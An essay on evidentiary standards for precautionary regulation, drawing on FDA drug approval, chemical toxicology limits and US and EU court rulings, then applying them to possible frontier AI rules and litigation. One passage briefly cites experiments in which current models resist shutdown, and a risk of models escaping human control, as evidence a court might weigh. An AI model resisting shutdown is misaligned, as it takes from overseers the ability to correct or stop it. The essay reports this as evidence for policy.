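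For costly measures, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* favours tripwires over forecasts. A developer or government commits in advance to stricter measures if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. Someone must still decide which test result should trigger the measures, and that depends on how much more likely the result is when the danger is real than when it isn't.

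## How did drug law come to demand proof before sale?

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and that it works. The company bears the burden of proof, as the Wingspread group wanted, and people who favour early AI rules often point to drug law as an example of precaution that works. The history only partly supports them, because Congress passed each main piece of the law after medicines had killed or maimed people, though in 1962 nearly all the victims lived abroad.

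Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could take a mislabelled medicine off the market, but nobody had to test a medicine before selling it. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had used safely as a tablet and a powder against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, named it Elixir Sulfanilamide and sent out 633 shipments. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

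Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, but the company had no legal duty to run tests or check the literature. According to the FDA, a bill to replace the 1906 law had been stalled in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress strengthened the bill's drug provisions and passed it, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. From then on, companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The requirement was fairly weak, because a company could start selling if the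 FDA did not object within a set period, initially 60 days.

### Thalidomide, a near-miss for the United States

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many women took for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* explains that no formal rules yet specified what data a company had to submit, but Kelsey thought the file "too positive". She refused to approve the drug on such poor evidence, and kept refusing despite constant pressure from Merrell. Reports that thalidomide damaged nerves in adults added to her doubts, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

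In late 1961, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug had reached 46 countries and harmed more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide-Revisited*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States, where the drug had not been approved for sale. Some of the mothers in the American cases had taken it abroad, and others got it from American doctors, to whom companies could freely send experimental drugs as long as they were labeled as experimental.

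Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects. The company could not have found them with ordinary rodent tests either, because thalidomide doesn't cause them in pregnant rats and mice, as *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out. What protected Americans was the burden of proof. Kelsey did not need to show that thalidomide was dangerous; it was enough that Merrell had not shown it was safe. (The same rule would have held back a harmless drug with an equally thin file, which is where the costs come from.)

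Thalidomide was close to a near-miss for the United States, and it led to a binding law. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill before Congress, but it aimed mainly to lower drug prices and lacked support. Mikami (2017), in *Orphans in the Market*, describes how Congress removed most of the price provisions after thalidomide, focused the bill on safety and efficacy, and passed it in October 1962. This gives some hope that a close call will be enough for AI, although Americans could see from Germany what they had escaped, and most near-misses come with no such example.

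The best-known part of the 1962 law required proof that a drug works. Thalidomide did work; it was a very effective sedative and also stopped nausea, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson (2024) therefore argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy, and that it caused a worse one by keeping good drugs from patients.

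They are right about the efficacy requirement, but the law had other parts. Drugs had been approved automatically if the FDA didn't object, and the law now required the FDA to approve them explicitly. The agency also made companies notify it before they began human trials, since thalidomide had reached American patients through such trials.

Drug law began as a reaction to harm, but it now works as a precaution. After one poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, Congress required safety evidence for thousands of unrelated substances before any of them had hurt anybody. Legislators who want early AI rules need to generalize in the same way, from a few cases to a whole class of products, but without a similar disaster to prompt them.

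### What a company has to prove

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-author Carson Ezell call this kind of system "approval regulation". A regulator makes a company run tests before taking some further step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

Drug testing starts in animals. If the results look acceptable, the company notifies the FDA and begins Phase I, in which a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug to reveal basic toxicity. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works and for the right dose. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits a large dossier, and the FDA approves the drug for a particular use or refuses. After approval, the agency can still demand more studies,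 change the label or take the drug off the market.

The law requires "substantial evidence" of efficacy, which it defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Under the FDA's regulations, such a study needs a clear objective, a valid comparison with a control group, a way of assigning patients (usually at random) that keeps the groups alike, precautions against bias, reliable measurements and a sound analysis. The control group matters most because, if 60 of 100 patients recover on a new drug, nobody can tell whether it helped without knowing how many would have recovered anyway. The FDA traditionally wanted two such studies, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one study plus confirmatory evidence.

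Companies test a drug more when sales depend on the results, and they are much less diligent once it is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. This should worry anyone who would release an AI model first and collect the safety evidence afterwards.

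### The Animal Rule

Some drugs can't go through Phase III at all. No decent researcher would expose volunteers to smallpox or nerve gas to see whether a treatment saves them. The FDA proposed a way around this in 1999 and adopted it in 2002, a few months after letters containing anthrax had killed five Americans. Under the Animal Rule, the agency may accept animal studies as proof of efficacy if human trials would be unethical and field studies are not feasible. There are four conditions:

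- Scientists understand reasonably well how the poison or germ does its damage and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that scientists know well enough to rely on.
- The study measures something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of major illness.
- Data on how the drug behaves in animals and humans allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

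The company must still test the drug's safety in humans, and if an emergency makes it possible, the company must also study how well the drug works in people. The first approval came in 2003, for a pill that soldiers take before possible exposure to the nerve agent soman.

The rule shows that a careful regulator can accept indirect evidence about a disaster that nobody is allowed to stage, but it sets a demanding standard for that evidence. Thalidomide tests in rodents gave a clear result that was wrong for humans, and the first two conditions are meant to guard against that kind of error. By the same standard, researchers who simulate a failure in an AI model would need to explain why the behaviour should carry over to real use, and ideally repeat the result in quite different tests.

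The Animal Rule is an imperfect comparison because it helps companies get treatments approved that people would mostly take when their lives were already in danger. AI rules would use proxy evidence to restrict products that people want, much as chemical regulators use animal tests to show harm. A government could reasonably require different amounts of evidence for approving a treatment and for restricting a product.

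### What did the proof cost?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs had fallen from a little over forty a year in the decade before the law to about sixteen a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and he attributed essentially the whole fall to the law.

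Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a useless drug, so if the law was keeping many useless drugs off the market, drugs introduced after 1962 should have kept their sales better than earlier ones. He found little difference. Overall, he estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

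The first reply is that something else was also going on. New drugs had started to decline before 1962, and they declined in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), compared the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects causes common to both countries, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That is a heavy cost, but it is much less than the whole decline. (Britain introduced voluntary safety reviews in 1963, so it is not a perfect comparison.)

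The second reply is that doctors were poor judges of which drugs worked. From 1938 to 1962, companies could bring drugs to market on evidence of safety alone. The FDA then had experts review whether those drugs worked, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for these, and sometimes taking them instead of something better, so Peltzman's test based on sales probably missed a good deal of waste.

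The burden also fell especially hard on drugs for rare diseases. When the FDA first made companies register their experimental drugs, the companies withdrew a quarter of them. According to Mikami, one physician at the time guessed that most of the withdrawn drugs had little commercial value. The FDA approved only ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before 1983. Congress then passed the Orphan Drug Act, which offered companies financial incentives without changing the standard of proof. By 2010 the FDA had approved more than 350 such drugs, though some are now extremely expensive.

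Requiring proof before sale involves a trade-off between approving bad drugs and delaying good ones. Suppose a new drug will save 1,000 lives a year if it is good, but will kill 5,000 people before anyone notices if it is bad. Another trial would take one year and show which it is. If the chance that the drug is bad is 10 per cent, the trial prevents 500 deaths on average, but the delay causes 900. At 20 per cent, the trial prevents 1,000 deaths and the delay causes 800. The trial is worth running only if the chance exceeds about 17 per cent.

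A regulator concerned about reputation will tend to demand the trial in both cases. The victims of thalidomide are widely known, but patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it exists. In the 1970s the clinical pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna tried to draw attention to this loss with the term "drug lag", meaning that good drugs reached Americans later than people in other countries. An AI regulator would face the same temptation, since nobody could identify the patients a delayed model would have helped cure.

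### Should there be an FDA for AI?

Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported in May 2026 that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, wanted new AI models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Less than four weeks later, Trump signed a much milder order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton took up the idea of drug-style proof again that October, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

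The best argument for premarket approval is that it produces evidence. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Requiring approval would also settle what happens when tests are inconclusive, as the 2025 tests of whether AI models could help with biological weapons were. A regulator with a veto could have asked the companies to prove that their extra safeguards worked before releasing the models.

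Opponents reply that AI is too unlike a drug, partly because it is not a fixed product. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Developers and users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and Carpenter and Ezell see no clear point at which it becomes a new model that needs new approval.

This difficulty is real but not new. Elixir Sulfanilamide was a modified version of a safe drug, and the remedy was to treat the new formulation as a new product. The FDA is also working on the problem for medical devices, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produce varying outputs and change over time. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that such devices require a different kind of review before sale and rigorous monitoring afterwards.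 That could work for a model on a company's own servers, but it is much harder to see how it would work once anyone can download the weights and alter them.

A general-purpose model also has no defined use. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition and weighs its risks against the benefit to patients with that condition. It can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. Nobody can weigh risks against benefits in this way for a model that writes both school essays and computer viruses. However, a regulator may not need to know every use to check for the worst risks. Drug reviewers look for liver damage whatever the drug is for, and AI reviewers could likewise test every model for help with pathogens. They would still have to decide how much danger the benefits justify.

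The most serious objection seems to be that AI has no equivalent of a trial endpoint. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people like them. Three thousand harmless answers from a chatbot don't support a similar conclusion about catastrophe, because a terrorist is not a random user and will keep searching for a question that gets a dangerous answer.

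Drug regulators sometimes accept a substitute measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether the patient lives longer. Researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but no one can check a substitute measure of catastrophic AI risk this way before the first catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to approval.

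They also doubt that a regulator could enforce it. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers all help to keep unapproved drugs away from patients, and AI has few such gatekeepers. Approval is more practical because training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and only a few companies can afford it. However, the cost of approval might keep new competitors out. Foreign developers would remain out of reach without international agreement. Requiring approval before sale could also come too late, because thieves can steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug does no harm on the shelf.

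Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but that lighter rules could help create them. U.S. drug law developed this way, from inspection in 1906 to proof of safety in 1938 and proof of efficacy in 1962. But the country survived the disasters that prompted each step, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might be hard to recover from.

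*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a faster path, in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps eventually need permission to start. The notice resembles the one that drug companies have had to give before human trials since the 1960s. A government could demand the notice and the assessment now, because only the permission step depends on agreement about what counts as safe enough.

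## What evidence of harm have chemical regulators and courts required?

Officials who set limits for pesticides and industrial chemicals rely mostly on animal tests because, unlike drugs, these chemicals can't eventually be tested on patients who hope to benefit from them. Officials have used animal tests to set limits since the 1950s, often before anyone had identified a human victim. Companies have fought many of the resulting rules in court, and judges have had to decide how much evidence is enough.

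### From a rabbit to a legal limit

Researchers give groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and compare them with a group that gets none. The highest dose at which they find no harmful effect is the *no-observed-adverse-effect level*. Regulators divide this dose by *uncertainty factors* to estimate how much a person could take in every day for life with little risk.

The European Union's limit for the weedkiller glyphosate shows how this works. According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, the critical test was in pregnant rabbits, which showed no harmful effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The regulators divided by 100:

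acceptable daily intake = 50 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram

For a person who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 35 milligrams a day. One factor of ten allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rabbits, and the other protects people who are more sensitive than average.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a stricter limit on a chemical when it knows less about it. Under EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a guide to the method, scientists divide the dose from an animal study by an extra factor of ten if the animals took the chemical for only a short part of their lives, and by another if they know only the lowest harmful dose. In the guide's hypothetical example, rats take a chemical for 90 days and tolerate 5 milligrams. Three factors of ten make 1,000, which the scientists reduce to 800 because the study used a large number of rats, so the limit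 is about 0.006 milligrams. If they knew only that 25 milligrams made the rats ill, they would start from that dose and apply a fourth factor of ten, which would lower the limit to about 0.003 milligrams. A company that wants a looser limit therefore has a reason to pay for a better study.

The EPA says the original choice of ten seems to have been "rather arbitrary", though later data gave it some support. It regards the resulting limit as a rough estimate that could be off by a factor of ten, and warns against treating every dose below the limit as safe and every dose above it as dangerous.

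Regulators can also set different limits from similar studies. In 2016 the American limit for glyphosate was 1.75 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day and the European one was 0.3, according to *Concerns over use of glyphosate-based herbicides and risks associated with exposures*. Both relied on manufacturers' data that outsiders typically couldn't check, and one independent team thought even the European limit was probably at least three times too high. European regulators still raised it to 0.5. They later reconsidered the reliability of the rabbit study and based the limit mainly on dogs, which had tolerated 53 milligrams, but kept it at 0.5, according to *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance glyphosate*. Australia and Canada use 0.3, according to *Glyphosate internal dose estimation*.

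The method is still useful, because regulators don't have to prove for every chemical how a rabbit differs from a person. But a study with few animals is less likely to reveal a mild effect, so it can produce a higher "harmless" dose than a thorough study would. The method also works only if a harmless dose exists. The EPA's guide assumes that changes in a single cell could be enough to cause cancer, so any exposure carries some risk and dividing the dose never makes it safe. This matters for asbestos and benzene, which both cause cancer and led to important court cases.

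Legislators could borrow the idea of a margin for AI. If a model that scored 80 on some test of skill with pathogens seemed dangerous, a rule could demand safeguards from a score of 40. Toxicologists, however, can check their factors against chemicals whose effects on both animals and people they know. Nobody can yet compare a model's test scores with the casualties it causes, so a factor of two for AI would be as arbitrary as the toxicologists' ten originally was. (That did not stop the toxicologists, and they were probably right to go ahead.)

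The distinction between *hazard*, the ability to do harm, and *risk*, which also depends on how much of the chemical people take in, also applies to AI. A red-team finding is mostly evidence of hazard, because it shows that a model can do something dangerous. A regulator still has to estimate how many people would get the model to do it.

### Who has to produce the evidence?

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) left most of the burden of proof with the government. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first. To order tests, the EPA had to write a formal rule and find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that there was substantial exposure to it. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could order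 tests to look for more. The legal scholar Rothschild (2024) writes that the vast majority of the chemicals have never gone through safety tests.

The European Union took nearly the opposite approach in 2006 with REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. The best-known part is Article 5, *No data, no market* (2014), as reproduced on the British government's legislation website. Where REACH requires registration, generally from one tonne a year, companies may not make or sell a chemical until they have registered it. To register, a company must submit data about the chemical, and more data for larger tonnages.

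The European Union (2025) still bases REACH on the principle that manufacturers, importers and users must ensure that their chemicals do not harm health or the environment, and it cites the precautionary principle in support. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance slightly overstates this duty when it tells companies that they have to prove that their chemicals pose no hazard. Registering a chemical does not mean it has been approved, and many hazardous chemicals are registered. To restrict a registered chemical, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk. Companies need permission for each use only if the substance is on a list of especially dangerous ones.

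REACH shifts the burden of producing information onto companies much further than it shifts the burden of proving safety. Even this makes a large difference when nobody knows anything about a chemical. Under the original TSCA, a company could usually sell a chemical without any data on it, while under REACH it can't.

A similar AI rule would forbid companies from releasing a frontier model until they had filed specified test results. Legislators could pass it without first agreeing on which results are good enough, but they would still need a list of tests worth running. AI regulators have much less to draw on here than chemical regulators, who have internationally agreed test protocols.

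### Why did the American asbestos ban fail?

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, because by the 1980s nobody seriously doubted that it killed people. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979 and had a panel review over a hundred studies. In 1989 it banned most asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

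The industry sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The decision rested in large part on two phrases in TSCA. The EPA needed "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate after considering everything in the record. The judges read this as a stricter test than the one they normally apply to agency rules. The EPA also had to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

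The EPA had compared a ban with taking no further action, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. The judges held that it should have started with the mildest measure, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each measure before considering a harsher one. Since a ban is the harshest measure, it needed the most justification. The EPA had thought the calculation pointless because it believed that no level of exposure was safe, but the judges replied that Congress had not asked it to reduce the risk to zero.

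The court also faulted the EPA for ignoring the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos, reasoning that a death counts the same whichever product causes it. Engineers commissioned by the EPA had warned that some asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, and worse brakes could cause more deaths than the asbestos did. PVC, whose manufacture involves another carcinogen, would replace some asbestos water pipes.

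Some parts of the asbestos ban would have cost a great deal for each life saved. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million a life. The ban as a whole would have cost only about $2 million to $5 million a life, because brakes accounted for most of the deaths and were relatively cheap to replace. The Fifth Circuit was tempted to uphold the ban on brakes, and would have been more willing to if the EPA had studied the substitutes.

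The EPA had counted only the lives its ban would save by 2000, although asbestos often kills decades after exposure. It described the lives saved after that as an unquantified benefit and relied on them to justify the cost. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits can decide a close case, but not that they can make up for a huge gap between costs and quantified benefits. An agency that tried to ban an AI system under such a law would be in a much worse position, because it would have no credible estimate of the harm from the catastrophes it hoped to prevent, and nearly all of its benefits would be unquantified.

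The EPA also made a procedural error. It estimated exposure for some products from similar activities but revealed this only after the hearings had closed, so nobody could dispute the method. An AI regulator could run into the same problem, with better reason to withhold its evidence. The most persuasive test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen may contain details that nobody should publish, yet the companies subject to the rule must have a fair chance to challenge the test.

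According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, the part of the ban that survived covered flooring felt, a few kinds of paper and board, and any product that had not historically contained asbestos. Products in the last group could not yet have hurt anyone, but they were much easier to ban because no existing business depended on them. This is an argument for setting limits on a dangerous AI ability before companies start to sell it.

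After the ruling, the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the original TSCA, and Rothschild explains that lawyers long considered the law a "dead letter". Preparing such a record is also expensive. Nakayama (1992) cites a judge who complained in an earlier case that $7.6 million and 150 staff years of work had gone into preventing one cancer death every 13 years.

Congress reformed the law in 2016 with large majorities from both parties. It deleted the words "least burdensome" but still required the EPA to have substantial evidence. The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and consider it only when choosing what to do about the risk. The agency can order tests more easily, and it must make a finding about each new chemical before a company may manufacture it.

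The work was still slow under the new law. In 2019 a court ruled that the EPA could not leave old uses of asbestos, such as insulation already in buildings, out of its evaluation, so the agency had to plan a second one to cover them (EPA, 2021). In March 2024, 35 years after the first ban, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States. The science had not been the main obstacle.

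### Lead in petrol

Other laws require less evidence. The Clean Air Act once let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages. Lead was known to be poisonous, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and no study could prove that lead from car exhausts had made anyone ill. Ethyl Corporation, a leading maker of the lead additive, sued the EPA.

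In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington voted five to four to uphold the EPA's rule limiting lead in gasoline. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that endangering people means threatening them with harm, so the agency did not have to wait for harm to occur. Because danger depends on both probability and severity, a small chance of great harm can justify a rule as well as a large chance of small harm can. The court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when a law was precautionary and the evidence was at the edge of scientific knowledge. The EPA could reason from trends, theory and incomplete data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

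The following year Congress wrote a similar standard into the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA may act on pollution that it can reasonably expect to endanger health. Later data supported the agency's judgement. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, roughly tracking the decline in the use of lead in petrol.

### Benzene and the need for a significant risk

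Workers who breathe a lot of benzene are more likely to get leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it considered feasible. It had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million or below and did not estimate how many lives the change would save.

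The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, again by five votes to four, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that OSHA must first find that existing conditions more likely than not pose a *significant risk*. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol fumes to be so. He left the agency to decide where between these two figures a risk becomes significant.

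The test let OSHA use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not require scientific certainty. In 1987 OSHA produced a numerical estimate of the risk and again set the limit at 1 part per million. The extra work took seven years, during which the legal limit remained ten times higher.

The Ethyl and Benzene rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they interpret different laws. Congress had told the EPA to act on danger and OSHA to adopt standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. So the people who draft an AI law can largely choose how much evidence its regulator will need. They should choose deliberately, since judges will otherwise have to infer the requirement from incidental wording.

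### Europe's limit on hypothetical risks

European judges addressed this question in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had been giving pigs and poultry small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The European Union banned this in 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had conclusively shown that this was happening, and the Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban in court.

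The court upheld the ban. It held that the Union may act before science has fully established that a risk is real or how large it is, but not on a *purely hypothetical* risk, one based on conjecture without scientific support. The data available at the time must adequately support the concern. Officials may also depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

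Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in the guts of rats. This is fairly close to a simulated failure, because the researchers had produced the feared event under artificial conditions and the dispute was over whether it would also happen on farms and in hospitals.

### Statutes need less evidence than agency rules

The American cases discussed so far all concern rules that agencies wrote under powers from Congress. A legislature needs far less evidence when it passes a statute itself. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a dispute about cable television, the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A challenger has to rule out every conceivable reasonable basis for the law, and such challenges almost never succeed.

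California's legislators therefore did not have to prove that a frontier model could kill fifty people before they passed SB 53. It was enough that a reasonable legislator might think so. This is a low bar for a law with large effects, but voters can remove legislators who speculate badly, and they can't remove the staff of an agency. (The bar is much higher when a law restricts a constitutional right such as free speech.)

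An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Judges then check whether the result is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Regulators had required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, but the Reagan administration cancelled the requirement, arguing that many people would detach the belts. The Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary because the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone.

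Under *State Farm*, an agency must look at the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem and explain how its choice follows from the facts. It may act under uncertainty, but it must explain why the uncertainty supports its particular choice, not merely cite it. An agency must also meet this test to repeal a rule, so an early AI rule would be somewhat harder to drop than its supporters may promise.

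Judges are more lenient about scientific predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The Supreme Court upheld this instruction in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided in the same month as *State Farm*. It held that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

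People who want early AI rules can find support in *Baltimore Gas*, but the Court in that case accepted a prediction that a technology would be safe. An agency that considered frontier models harmless and refused to regulate them could rely on the case just as well.

This deference covers an agency's scientific judgements, not its reading of statutes. For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court has also expected clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a rule of vast economic and political significance.

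An agency that tried to license AI models under an old consumer protection law would probably lose on these grounds, no matter how good its test results were. A new statute could avoid the problem by stating which models the agency may regulate, what it may require and how much evidence it needs.

Governments can also avoid these tests by overseeing AI informally, but that may leave no public record to examine. In September 2026 an ethics watchdog sued the Trump administration for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

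### Would test results be enough for an AI rule?

Suppose Congress has given an agency power over dangerous AI models, and the agency wants to ban the release of any model that gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. Three independent laboratories have found that models can give such help, in trials where volunteers worked with harmless substitutes for pathogens. No one has yet used a pathogen made this way in an attack.

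If the statute covers models that "endanger" the public, *Ethyl* would strongly support the agency's case, because a pandemic's severity would make up for a low probability and three consistent trials are clearly more than a hunch.

If the statute requires a significant risk, the agency has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would improve their chances and how many victims there would be. The trials provide evidence only about the second. The agency could make cautious assumptions about the other two, but the Benzene plurality said such assumptions need support from reputable scientists. Reputable scientists' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a court could rule for or against the agency.

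The agency would probably lose under the original wording of TSCA. It would have to show that user checks, monitoring and filters would not be enough, and estimate the costs and benefits of each. It would also have to consider substitutes. If banned users would switch to a foreign model with fewer safeguards, the rule might increase the danger, just as inferior asbestos-free brakes might have killed more people than asbestos.

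The *Pfizer* judgment would support the agency, because results from three laboratories are the kind of scientific support that the European court asked for. The outcome is less clear for a rule against models that might one day escape human control. If the only evidence were theoretical argument, a court could well call the risk hypothetical. Experiments in which current models resist shutdown would help, to the extent that judges believed the behaviour would carry over to real use.

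The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, like the 2025 tests of whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. Inconclusive results give little support to a state that must find a significant risk, but they could be enough to stop a release if the developer had to show that its model was safe.

A well-drafted statute could support an early AI rule based on tests alone. But whether the rule survives in court would depend on more than the strength of those tests. A court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban even though the agency had over a hundred studies to support it.

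### When a disclosure rule becomes a free-speech case

A rule that only requires companies to publish information avoids most of these difficulties because it bans nothing. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can compel companies to say. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, states can generally require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. Judges then require little more than a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose.

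Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to narrow this rule. In December 2025 it challenged a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI wants to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. A safety report does neither, so under xAI's reading the lenient test would no longer protect most AI transparency laws. It could also stop protecting many financial, environmental and health disclosure requirements.

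The district court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three levels of scrutiny the judges could apply. The company wants *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive. The district court used an intermediate level, which requires the state to have a valid interest in the disclosure. California's supporters want *rational basis* review, the most lenient. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state has also argued that the law serves "an important governmental interest", which would help it at the intermediate level.

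The amount of evidence a legislature needs can vary greatly with the level of scrutiny a court applies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on laboratory studies in which, for instance, children made louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. The Court found no proof that the games caused real aggression, and held that the state had to bear the risk of uncertainty. If judges applied strict scrutiny to AI safety rules, red-team findings and simulated failures would be open to the same objection, that behaviour in a laboratory does not prove harm outside it.

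A broad win for xAI could therefore endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Opponents of the suit told Transformer that this is unlikely but would have tremendous consequences. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue, and lawsuits could delay a law for months while models improve. The Knight Institute defends the law before the appeals court in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that a few large companies control the information the public needs to make informed decisions.

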